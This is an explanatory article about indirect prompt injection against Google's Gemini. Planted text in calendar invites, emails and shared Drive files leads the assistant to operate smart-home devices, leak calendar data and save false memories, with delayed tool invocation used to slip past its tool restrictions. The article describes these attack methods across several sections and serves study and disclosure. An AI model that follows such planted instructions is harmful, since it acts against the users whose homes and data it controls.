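# Prompt injection through calendar invites and shared content that triggers smart-home actions

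## How an AI assistant comes to read messages and control a home

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The attacker writes instructions in ordinary language and places them where the model will read them, and the model then acts on them as if they came from a legitimate user. In one variant, instructions in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document cause the model to control devices in someone's home, for example by turning on lights, starting a boiler or opening a window. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this against Google's Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using their own accounts.

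Gemini is an assistant, a product that uses a language model to answer requests and act through other services. Google gave it access to mail and calendars so it could answer questions about a person's day, and to lights and thermostats so people could control them by asking. The attack uses both kinds of access in the way Google intended.

### Two ordinary requests

Suppose someone types "What's on my calendar today?" into the Gemini app on a phone, an example from Google's help page for connecting Gemini to Gmail, Docs, Drive and Calendar. The question goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The context also includes the conversation so far and may also include facts about the user that Gemini saved earlier. None of that lists today's meetings, so Gemini has to fetch them.

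Nassi and colleagues describe how Gemini does this. A central model called the orchestrator (in early 2025, a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro) interprets the request and plans a series of tasks. It gives each task to an agent, a component that handles one service, such as Google Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. Each agent has its own tools, which are functions that read data or carry out an action. The calendar agent has tools to list, create, change and delete events. For this request, it calls the tool that lists events, gets the day's entries from Google Calendar, and passes them to the orchestrator as text. The orchestrator receives only this output, because Google keeps the rest of the agent's context private as a safeguard. Gemini then writes its reply, perhaps that there is a dentist's appointment at two.

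The titles of the user's meetings are now in the same context as the user's question, and other people may have written some of those titles.

Gemini handles "Turn on the boiler" the same way as the calendar lookup. The words enter the context, the orchestrator selects the Google Home agent, and the agent calls a tool that passes the command to Google Home. A result comes back as text, and Gemini generates a reply that the boiler is on. In both cases the model only sends and receives text, but this tool call also turns on a boiler in the user's house.

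The model controls a device by sending requests to ordinary program code, an arrangement that Google describes in its documentation for developers who build their own products on Gemini models. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the model determines when to call a function and supplies the parameters, and controlling smart-home devices is among the uses that Google names. Google's *Function calling tutorial* takes a lamp as its example. The developer gives the model a description of a function that sets the light. When a user asks for a change, the model outputs a request to call that function, with values such as a brightness of 50 and a colour temperature of "daylight". The program then runs the function and sends the result back to the model. Google notes that the Gemini interface "does not call this function directly", which leaves the developer in control of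 how and when it runs. The program can therefore refuse the request, or ask the user about it, before the device acts.

The model's requests depend on everything in its context, including text from earlier in the conversation. T3's *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* gives the example of a user who says "turn off the living room lights" and then "turn them back on". The model can work out what "them" refers to only if the earlier request is still in its context. Gemini on Google's speakers sometimes lost track of exchanges like this, and Google shipped a fix in November 2026. An assistant that let no earlier text affect its later actions would be safer in one respect but frustrating to use.

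### Why a model has no fixed line between instructions and data

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A calendar program stores a meeting's title in its own field and displays it as text, whatever it contains. If a colleague names a meeting "Delete everything", the program displays that title without deleting anything.

Programmers learned this from attacks on databases. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a careless program will paste whatever a user typed into a command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name can then change what the command does, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the value separately, so the command is already fixed when the database processes the value. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*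 explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. Its context is one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The calendar may store a meeting title in its own field, but that separation is lost once an agent turns the day's events into text for a model.

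Developers can put markers around the title and tell the model that everything between them is data. They can also train the model to give more weight to the user's instructions than to anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Both probably help. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model tend to treat the text between them as data, whereas a database engine always treats whatever fills the blank in a query as data. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can SQL injection.

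In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) quotes a Google paper on agents by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive. They concede that current models do not provide "rigorous separation" of system and user instructions from untrustworthy outside text, yet they also urge developers to parse and separate these inputs carefully. Willison, a programmer, objects that this advice implies a solution that does not exist, since unambiguous separation is not possible. He seems to be right about the models that companies use today, and the paper's own admission is the best evidence for his view. A well-trained model may still ignore a great many planted instructions, but there is no guarantee that it will ignore them all.

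People want assistants to act on what their messages contain, so an assistant can't simply ignore every request it finds in them. Google suggests asking Gemini to check an email from Alice about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar. The assistant then has to take the details of the entry, including the date, from Alice's email. If she also wrote "please put down Friday as well, we're leaving early", a helpful assistant might reasonably do that too. Her harmless request is both information about the trip and an instruction. Much ordinary correspondence combines the two, which makes a rule like "treat emails as data" hard to state precisely and even harder to enforce.

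### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. They type text meant to bypass the product's restrictions or make it reveal its hidden instructions. Researchers first showed this against GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and users were soon trading similar tricks for ChatGPT.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack in which an outsider places instructions in content that an assistant reads on the user's behalf, and the assistant follows them. Nassi and colleagues distinguish this from direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker rather than the victim. Google warns users about both forms in *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, which describes attackers who submit queries themselves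 and attackers who share malicious content that a user later refers to without meaning any harm.

Greshake and colleagues based their argument on retrieval, the step in which an application fetches outside text and adds it to the context. Retrieval means that an attacker no longer needs access to the conversation and can instead leave text where the application is likely to fetch it. They compared processing such text to running arbitrary code, which in computer security means that an outsider can make a machine run a program of the outsider's choosing. The comparison may be a little too strong, since a computer runs the code it gets and a model may not follow the instructions it reads, but it does capture how much can go wrong when a model also has tools. The harms they list include data theft, fraud, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next.

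Greshake and colleagues backed this up with working attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot built on GPT-4, on code-completion systems, and on applications they had built for the purpose. In one attack, Bing Chat was running in the sidebar of Microsoft's web browser, where it could read the page the user had open, and instructions invisible to the user affected it. These demonstrations showed that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The paper was also ahead of the products in some respects. It described attackers emailing instructions to a personal assistant that can read mail, look up private data and send messages. It also suggested that an attacker might only need to state a goal and could leave the model to work out the steps. An assistant controls a boiler through a tool, just as it sends email, so the home attacks of 2025 fit the pattern the paper had described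 two years earlier.

### The devices Gemini can operate today

Two Google products now let people control a home through Gemini. One is the Gemini app on a phone or tablet, which the user must first connect to Google Home, the app for setting up and managing smart-home devices. Google says the Gemini app can then control lights, outlets, switches, air conditioners, thermostats, heaters, fans, curtains, blinds, shutters, televisions, speakers and other smart devices, such as washing machines, coffee makers and vacuum cleaners. The user grants permission once for every home and device the account can control in Google Home, including any added later. On Android, the app can also start routines, which are sets of actions the user has set up in advance.

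Boilers and windows do not appear on that list, though Nassi and colleagues operated both. Google says its examples are only a few of the common devices, and the app can turn a device on or off by name, so it could control a boiler on a smart switch. Google added hot-water controls for older Nest thermostats in Britain and the EU in September 2025, according to its Google Home release notes (Google, 2026), but that entry concerns the Home app's own controls and does not mention Gemini.

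Google restricts the phone connection to personal accounts and does not offer it in the Gemini web app or in Live, the mode for free-flowing spoken conversation. Gemini will not unlock a door from the phone or complete any action on a security device that needs a PIN. Google also tells users that home controls are for convenience only, and warns them not to rely on Gemini for anything that could injure someone if it failed to start or stop.

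The other product is Gemini for Home, which replaces the older Google Assistant on smart speakers and displays. In *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*, Alexander announced early access in the United States and said Google planned to reach more countries in 2026. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* now lists twenty countries, including Australia and Switzerland. Smart-home control and calendar features are free. Once a household switches, everyone in the home can use the new assistant, and the household cannot return to the old one. Google's *Control your home devices by voice* lists commands for lights, thermostats, plugs, switches, televisions and security camera video, but Google says users cannot disarm a security system by voice.

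Gemini for Home was still labelled "early access" in October 2026, according to the release notes in Droid Life's *Google Home Gets 14+ Improvements in Fresh Update* (2026). In late November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google had finished rolling out faster responses to common smart-home commands. Nassi and colleagues did their experiments before Gemini for Home reached the public, so their results apply directly to the phone app and only by analogy to the speakers.

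### Where the two abilities meet

Google's page about connected apps presents Gemini as a single assistant that, with the user's permission, summarises email, creates calendar events and manages the devices in Google Home. If an app is available for a request, Gemini uses it automatically. This is convenient, and most people who connect their calendar and heating to Gemini will never have reason to regret it.

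Anyone who sends a calendar invitation chooses its title. When the user asks about the day ahead, that title can end up in the context of a model that has no fixed way to mark it as data rather than instructions. A read-only assistant could still be manipulated, but the damage would be limited to what it told the user. If the assistant is connected to Google Home, the manipulation could also lead it to turn on the boiler.

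## How an outsider's text reaches the assistant

An attacker needs very little access to get text to Gemini. Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send it an email, an invitation or a shared file, but has no password and no inside knowledge of how Google built the assistant. By the researchers' rating, someone with a computing degree could prepare the attack on an ordinary laptop in under a day, and could reach more people just by sending more invitations.

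The rating doesn't consider whether an attacker can identify a suitable victim. The study assumes a victim who uses Gemini for mail, meetings and home appliances. A stranger with a list of email addresses can't easily tell which ones belong to such people, though a former flatmate probably could.

### Calendar invitations

A calendar event has two obvious places for free text, the title and the description. Nassi and colleagues put their injected prompts in titles. But Gemini also reads descriptions, attendees and times when it answers questions about a schedule, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). An attacker can therefore use the description as well. A question such as "what are my next events?" makes the assistant fetch the text. The recipient doesn't have to open or accept the event, as long as it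 is on the calendar.

The "Add invitations to my calendar" setting controls whether an unsolicited event gets onto the calendar. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes its three options.

| Setting | Invitation from a stranger | Invitation from a known sender |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone | Goes straight onto the calendar | Goes straight onto the calendar |
| Only if the sender is known | Arrives by email only | Goes straight onto the calendar |
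| When I respond to the invitation in email | Stays off the calendar until the user responds | Stays off the calendar until the user responds |

Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the middle option as a defence against spam. A known sender is anyone in the user's contacts or organisation, or anyone the user has interacted with before.

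Sources disagree about which option is the default today, though most recent ones say it is "From everyone". Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* (2026) described automatic adding as the factory setting in November 2026, and Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* gives the same default in an article about a Google fraud warning from that June. However, Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page the scheduling company updated in September 2026, says Google adds events automatically only after earlier contact with the sender. Chrome Unboxed's *Google Calendar is now automatically enabling spam protection on your behalf* may explain the conflict, as it reports that Google switched on the stricter option for some users without their asking. Google's help page names no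 default. An account whose owner has never changed the setting is probably on "From everyone", but only checking the setting can confirm this.

Employers and universities can choose a default for their own staff and students. Brown University changed its default from "From everyone" to known senders only because of a worldwide increase in phishing by calendar invitation, according to its *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*. Users at Brown can still switch back. Mount Holyoke College made the same change on 1 December 2025.

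The permissive default lets an invitation bypass the spam filter. Infobae notes that the event appears on the calendar even if the email announcing it went to spam, and Mount Holyoke College's *Google Calendar default settings change to reduce spam* cites the same problem. Even when Gmail correctly filters the email, Gemini can still find the invitation's text when it looks up the day's appointments.

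Calendar scams show that strangers can get text onto people's calendars in bulk. In March 2026 the security company Malwarebytes documented scammers who used its name to put fake renewal receipts on people's calendars, each with a phone number for disputing the charge. Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) reports a projection by another security company, Sublime Security, that calendar phishing rose by about 33,000% between May and September 2026. The percentage is that large mostly because the starting number was small, and Sublime Security extrapolated from the traffic it monitors. These scams target human readers, and nothing in the reports suggests that the events contained instructions for an AI.

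### What the stricter settings stop

The middle setting, "Only if the sender is known", keeps a stranger's event off the calendar, so a question about the day's meetings should no longer bring the event's title into Gemini's context. The invitation still arrives by email, and if the user has also connected Gmail, the assistant may read the same text when the user asks about new messages. The strictest setting has the same gap, but unlike the middle one, it also keeps invitations from saved contacts off the calendar until the user replies.

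Both have a drawback for people who get legitimate invitations from strangers, such as for a job interview or a first meeting with a new client, the examples Exame gives. Google also warns that the middle setting might reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues suspect that this warning discourages people from choosing it. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how many people it has put off.

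Their better argument is that the attacker may be someone the victim knows. They imagine a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is, and a former friend who wants the windows open in order to steal from the apartment. These people are probably in the victim's contacts or have exchanged emails with them, so the calendar's known-sender setting accepts their invitations. That setting was designed for spam, which nearly always comes from strangers, but someone who wants to interfere with one particular home is much more likely to have met the person who lives there.

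Exame points out that a contact whose account has been hijacked still counts as a known sender, as does anyone for whom the user clicks "I know the sender" by mistake. The user can undo that mistake by deleting the address from Google's list of other contacts.

In August 2026 Google (2026) added a way to block individuals in Calendar, which removes the current event and stops further invitations from that person. This helps against a sender the user already considers a nuisance. Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker who's always spamming you* (2026) reports that Google was releasing the feature to Workspace customers and Workspace Individual subscribers, who pay for Google's office services. If it is still limited to those groups, most of the personal accounts that can control a home through the Gemini app don't have it.

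### Email and shared files

Email has no equivalent of the calendar setting. Anyone who has the address can send a message, and it arrives without the recipient having to accept it. When a user asks Gemini for recent emails, the assistant fetches their subject lines. Nassi and colleagues used subject lines to deliver two of their attacks, one that started a Zoom video call and one that leaked the subjects of other emails. The body of an email enters the context when the user asks what it contains or asks for a summary.

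The year before, Martin and Yeung (2024) had shown that instructions in the body of an email could reach the assistant. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* describes their tests for the AI security company HiddenLayer. Gemini for Workspace put the assistant in a sidebar next to Gmail, Slides and Drive. The researchers emailed themselves a message with planted instructions and asked Gemini what the message contained. Gemini addressed them by a silly name and recited a poem. A second message, with its instructions in white text that a reader would not see, made Gemini tell the user that their password had been compromised and direct them to a lookalike web address to change it.

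A presentation could pass an outsider's instructions to the assistant without a question from the user. The sidebar in Slides tried to summarise a presentation as soon as someone opened it, including the speaker notes, which an audience never sees. Instructions in those notes replaced the summary with a poem based on the lyrics of a 1980s pop song.

The Drive tests are the most relevant to shared content. Martin and Yeung put two files in one account, a rant about bananas and an unrelated document with planted instructions. When they asked for a summary of the rant, Gemini followed the instructions in the other file. They then shared the planted document with a second account and got the same result there after renaming it so that its title mentioned bananas. Gemini searches for files that seem relevant to a question, including ones that other people have shared, so a file can affect the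 answer even if the recipient has never opened it.

Google told Martin and Yeung that it would not fix the email problem, which it classed as intended behaviour, and gave a similar answer about Slides. At the time the worst result was a misleading message on a screen, though the decision looks complacent now. The tests were single examples and did not measure how often the attacks worked. They are best read as an early record of the entry routes in a product that Google has since changed.

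They are also better evidence for shared documents than the 2025 study. Nassi and colleagues name shared files as one of their three sources of attack, and a summary table in the paper lists a Google Doc as the carrier for four threats. In the text, however, they report that the instructions for three of the four arrived in meeting titles, and for the fourth they relied on an earlier blog post by someone else. They also consider requests for recent documents less frequent than requests for emails or meetings, so an attacker who shares a file may have to wait longer for the victim to make the request that triggers the attack.

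### Notifications and public listings

The routes described so far depend on the user asking for something or opening a file. Nassi and colleagues predicted that attackers would eventually avoid this requirement by targeting assistants that process messages as they arrive. Their example is Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, which summarises notifications automatically. Anyone able to send the phone a message could get text to such a model without the recipient opening the message or asking about it. The 2025 study did not test this, but researchers studied notifications in 2026.

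The other predicted attack doesn't require the victim's email address. An attacker could create a false restaurant listing on Google Maps with instructions in its name, and the text would enter the context of any assistant that retrieved the listing while searching for nearby places to eat. YouTube could be used the same way. The researchers call these listings "digital mines" because the attacker lays them without knowing who will set them off. Calendar settings wouldn't help, since the text comes from a public service. The researchers didn't test the idea in their paper. Because the attacker can't choose the victim, it would suit fraud or spam better than burglary of a particular house.

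### Between no click and one click

Security researchers often grade attacks by what the victim has to do. A one-click attack requires an action such as following a link, while a zero-click attack requires no action. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack. The victim has to ask the assistant about meetings or emails, but the researchers argue that an average user checks these several times a day, so the attacker can wait.

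The argument doesn't distinguish enough between checking a calendar and asking Gemini about it. Reading events in the Calendar app, however often, never puts the planted title into the model's context. How long an attacker has to wait depends on how often people ask Gemini about their calendars, and the paper has no figures on that. The attack on home devices also required the user to send an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, after Gemini answered.

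The attack takes effect when users ask their own assistant a question, and they may never have seen the message containing the injected instructions. Advice about one-click attacks teaches people to distrust strange links and unexpected attachments, but this attack doesn't show them either.

### The calendar route after the 2025 fixes

By June 2025 Google had deployed several defences in response to the study, including content classifiers that look for planted instructions. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could still take control of Gemini. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how the attacker put instructions in an event's description and sent the target an invitation. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini about their schedule. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked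 Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* gives "Am I busy this weekend?" as a question that would trigger the attack.

Gemini then summarised the target's private meetings and stored the summary in a new calendar event. It showed the target a harmless reply, so they had little reason to look further. According to *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026), participants could see the new event in many companies' calendar set-ups, and the attacker could read the summary there. This bypassed the privacy controls that normally hide one person's meetings from another.

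Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, described this as happening "without any direct user interaction" in a report quoted by The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). That is true in that the target never had to click on the invitation, but they did have to ask Gemini a question, so this was another half-click attack by the standard of the 2025 study.

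Miggo's result is good evidence that the first round of fixes had not closed the calendar route. The instructions were in plain language, and Çıtak reports that they got past a separate model Google used to detect malicious prompts. The result is weaker evidence about smart-home actions, because the demonstration leaked meeting data and did not involve any device. An assistant ordinarily reads calendars and adds events, but operating a boiler means moving to another service, where other safeguards may apply.

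CyberInsider reports that Google confirmed the finding and added mitigations, and Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) also reports new protections. On 19 January, the day Miggo's report came out, SiliconANGLE described the flaw as already mitigated.

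## How text read in one turn can cause an action in a later one

Google had built Gemini with restrictions to prevent a planted event title from triggering an action immediately. Without them, a user could ask about the day's events, and Gemini would fetch the title and turn on the boiler before its reply appeared. Nassi and colleagues got around the restrictions by spreading the attack over two turns, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the assistant does in response. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already reported the technique to Google in November 2023.

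### What Gemini already kept apart

Rehberger noticed one of the restrictions while testing Gemini, then called Bard. In *Google Gemini*, an early 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes having the assistant process content with planted instructions, such as an image, and observing which extensions it used. Extensions were tools that connected the assistant to other services. The assistant ran the extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace extension, which could open the user's email and documents.

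Rehberger concluded that when untrusted content entered the context, Gemini withheld its sensitive tools for the rest of that turn. He inferred this from Gemini's behaviour, so the exact rule is uncertain. He also gave Google some credit for the precaution because other companies had not yet adopted it.

By 2025 Google had also separated Gemini's agents, giving each a private working context. According to Nassi and colleagues, only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent can't call the Google Home agent.

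When the calendar agent reads a planted title, an attacker can misuse only that agent's tools. These tools can delete events, for example, but none of them can operate a boiler.

### How the attack waits for a reply

The calendar agent has to include event titles in its output because the user asked for them. If one of those titles contains an instruction, the instruction reaches the orchestrator, the only component that can start other agents. The instruction also stays in the conversation after Gemini replies.

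An attacker can attach a condition to a planted instruction so that it applies only when the user next says something ordinary. In the first turn, Gemini just lists the week's events. The user then types "thanks", which meets the condition and starts a second turn. No agent has fetched outside content in this turn, so the sensitive tools are available again. The orchestrator generates its response from the whole conversation, including the planted instruction. If the model follows the instruction, it starts the Google Home agent.

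The attack uses delayed tool invocation, in which planted text makes the assistant use a tool in a later turn, after an ordinary reply from the user. It breaks none of the restrictions described above. The calendar agent never starts the Home agent, its private context stays private, and Gemini uses no sensitive tool in the turn when it reads the invitation. But the planted text stays in the context after the restriction on tools ends.

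Google couldn't solve this by having Gemini disregard short replies, because a user who answers "yes" when Gemini asks whether to turn off the heating has authorised the action. A model has to use earlier text to interpret that "yes". In the same way, it can connect "thanks" with a condition that a stranger wrote into an event title, even though the user has authorised nothing.

In a design called plan-then-execute, the assistant plans all its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside content, so planted text can't add a step to that plan. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes delayed invocation as a way around this design. The plan covers only the current request, so the assistant makes a new one when the user sends another message. It bases the new plan on the conversation, which may now include the planted text.

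### Rehberger's first demonstration

Rehberger tested the idea with an email and a harmless document about cats in Google Drive. He planted instructions in the email for Gemini to carry out a task at the user's next request. He then had Gemini retrieve the email, and nothing unusual needed to happen at that point. When he sent his next message, Gemini ran the Workspace extension without his asking and brought the document's text into the chat.

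The immediate harm was small, because Gemini had only shown a user the user's own document. To steal the text, an attacker would need a way to get it out of the conversation. Google had already blocked the method Rehberger knew of, which sent data to an outside site through the web images Gemini displayed. On Embrace The Red, he therefore called the impact limited, but warned that it would be high if someone found another way to leak data or if Google added an extension that could write as well as read.

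Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue, though Rehberger could not tell how the company planned to address it. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* later reported that Google took no further steps against delayed invocation, because there was no longer a known way to extract the data.

That decision made some sense for an assistant that could only read private files, but much less once the assistant could operate a home. An attacker who wants to open a window doesn't need to get any data back, so closing the data leak doesn't stop them. Rehberger warned about extensions that write content and didn't mention household devices, but the same reasoning applies to both.

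### False memories from a document

In February 2025 Rehberger published a second attack, which he had reported to Google in December 2024. It used the same technique to change Gemini's long-term memory, a feature called Saved Info that Google had given paying subscribers. Saved Info stores facts about the user and brings them into later conversations. Gemini generally would not use its memory tool while processing untrusted content.

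Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how a researcher got past this. He uploaded a document that was mostly about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarize it. Instructions planted in the document made Gemini include a condition in the summary and end by offering to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. He then asked Gemini his age to check that the false memory had taken effect.

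The 2024 attack depended on the user happening to send another message. This one made a reply more likely by having Gemini ask a question, which is why Rehberger compared it to phishing. The condition appeared on the screen in the summary, and Gemini showed a notice linking to the saved information when it stored the memory. A careful user could have noticed either, though Rehberger expected hidden instructions to become harder to spot as assistants produced longer replies.

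He published videos of both demonstrations but no success rates. The demonstrations show that the restriction on sensitive tools could be bypassed and that the bypass still worked more than a year after he first reported it, but not how reliably it worked.

Google rated the memory attack as low in both likelihood and impact. In a statement to Ars Technica that the technology site Fudzilla reproduced, it said the attack relied on tricking someone into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the planted text. It added that memory had only a limited effect on a user's session and that the abuse was not scalable. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, since false memories might influence later conversations and decisions.

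Google's view of the likelihood was defensible for this document, because people rarely upload a stranger's file and then keep chatting about it. Its argument about impact is weaker, because long-term memory is meant to affect more than one session. Google's larger mistake was to rate the demonstration without giving enough weight to the technique behind it. An invitation can reach a calendar without the recipient doing anything, and people don't have to be tricked into asking about their own week. Controlling a boiler is also more serious than saving a false age to memory.

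Nassi and colleagues reported their calendar attacks, including those on windows, a boiler and lights, to Google in the same month that Rehberger published this attack. Google later blocked delayed invocation, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). But SafeBreach reported a related weakness in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had mitigated it.

### How well the "confused deputy" fits

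Rehberger called his 2024 attack a case of the confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy told the story behind the term in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. It concerns a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, and Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the directory that held them. That directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the company's billing information with debugging output.

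The compiler had the right to change that file, but the customer did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

The comparison with Gemini holds up to a point. A stranger has no permission to operate someone's boiler, but Gemini does, and the stranger uses a calendar entry to get Gemini to operate it. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions. Something similar happened when Google gave an assistant that read other people's event titles control of the devices in a home.

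However, Tymshare's compiler mixed up two real grants of authority, while the attacker in the home attack has none. The permission to run the boiler comes from the user, and Gemini mistakenly treats the attacker's request as the user's.

As a remedy, Hardy recommended capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own file. Typing the name of the billing file would have no effect, because a name carries no permission.

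"Turn on the boiler" might give an assistant a capability for the boiler, while "thanks" would give it none. But some component has to work out from ordinary language what the user has permitted. If that component is the model that has just read the attacker's text, the attacker can influence that decision too. Hardy's compiler didn't have this problem, because nobody could use a file name to give it new instructions.

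The NCSC therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, explains that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. That seems right for fixes inside the model, but ordinary code around the model can still block a tool call. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and the impact, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

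### The stages of a home attack

The confused deputy concept explains whose authority an attack uses, but little about how the attack progresses. Brodt and colleagues model this progression as a "promptware kill chain". Promptware is their word for prompts written to act like malicious software, and a kill chain is a security term for the stages an attacker goes through to reach a goal. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a plain-language version of their paper, uses the calendar invitation as an example.

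The model has seven stages, and attackers can skip or combine them. The paper's detailed analysis of the invitation study covers the attack that streamed video of the user through Zoom. Applying the same stages to a home device gives the following:

| Stage | What it would mean in a home attack | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted title enters Gemini's context | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gets past a limit on what the assistant will do | Yes, if Gemini restricts the tool |
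| Reconnaissance | The planted text makes the model find out what it can reach | No, if the attacker already knows |
| Persistence | The planted text remains available for later conversations | No |
| Command and control | The assistant fetches fresh instructions from the attacker | No |
| Lateral movement | The attack passes from the calendar agent to the Home agent | Yes |
| Actions on objective | The device operates | Yes |

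In discussing privilege escalation, Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean what a model is willing to do. The attacker doesn't take over an account or gain new access to the house, since the user has already given Gemini permission to control the devices. Escalation here mainly means jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. Turning on a light isn't normally forbidden, and they accept that initial access may be enough when an attacker wants something the model would normally do. In Gemini's case, the attacker had to get around the restriction on sensitive tools and other agents.

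The paper classifies delayed invocation inconsistently. The text discusses it under initial access, as a way to evade defences, but the table of incidents lists it under privilege escalation. The table seems right for a home attack, because the planted event title is already in the context when Gemini lists the week's events, and the delay lets the attacker use a tool that Gemini had withheld.

Planted text can persist in two ways. An invitation that stays on the calendar can bring the text back whenever the user asks about that event. A false entry in Saved Info is stronger because it enters every new conversation. A home attack needs neither, since a single command is enough to open a window and the planted text only has to last until the user's next message. SafeBreach also reports that delayed invocation in the 2025 study worked on Gemini's other tools but did not make it save memories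 or schedule recurring actions. It suspects that Google had a stricter check on those features, which would fit with Rehberger having published his memory attack that February.

However, an invitation that stays on the calendar gives the attacker more chances. If the user asks about the week and then closes the app without replying, the condition isn't met, but the invitation's title can enter the context again the next time the user asks.

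Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and argue that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 reached at least four. The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks that reached four stages, with at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the breakdown by period is added up. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, so the trend may partly reflect which attacks researchers found worth publishing.

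Another paper lists five stages for the attack in the invitation study, including persistence. Nassi is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. The number of stages is a poor guide to the danger, since an attack could skip persistence and still leave a home's window open.

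## What the 2025 smart-home demonstrations did and found

The evidence that a calendar invitation can trigger a physical action in a real home comes almost entirely from one experiment. Nassi and colleagues reported their results to Google on 22 February 2025. They attacked publicly available versions of Gemini, playing both attacker and victim. They used only their own accounts so that the effects would stay on their own devices and in their own homes.

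The researchers wanted to disprove a belief they thought was common in the industry, that attacking an AI product takes inside knowledge of the system, expensive computing equipment and an expert in machine learning. One working attack built without any of these disproves it, even without a measured success rate, which the researchers didn't publish. They hoped to change minds the way a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee had changed the car industry's view of security in 2015.

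### The products and the models

The study covered Gemini's web app, its phone app, and a version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. The smart-home attacks used the phone app, where Gemini had its Google Home tools.

The researchers don't record which model handled each demonstration. They name Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, but only as examples of what an assistant like this runs on. The omission matters because models differ a great deal in how readily they follow planted instructions. It also makes the experiment hard to repeat, since Google can replace the model behind an app without visibly changing the app.

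### From a polite reply to an open window

The researchers prepared a separate invitation for each of the three smart-home actions and put the instructions in the event's title. Each time, they scheduled the meeting with the "victim", who asked Gemini about upcoming meetings and then thanked it for reading them out.

When the victim thanked Gemini, it carried out the command in the invitation's title, a technique called delayed tool invocation. One invitation made Gemini open the windows, another made it start the boiler, and the third made it switch the lights. The victim had sent two messages, neither of which mentioned the home.

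The smart-home invitations listed a few polite replies as the cue. A follow-up question from the victim would not have matched, although a model may not apply the cue strictly. The invitation that deleted calendar entries had a much looser cue, which almost any reply would satisfy. The researchers don't explain the difference or compare how well the two kinds of cue worked.

The paper also doesn't identify the window opener or the boiler, or explain how either one connected to Google Home. This hardly affects the finding about Gemini, which only had to pass on a command that Google Home would accept. But it does affect how widely the most alarming result applies, since motorised windows are probably much rarer in homes than smart bulbs. The researchers mention unlocking doors as something a burglar might want, but they describe no demonstration with a lock.

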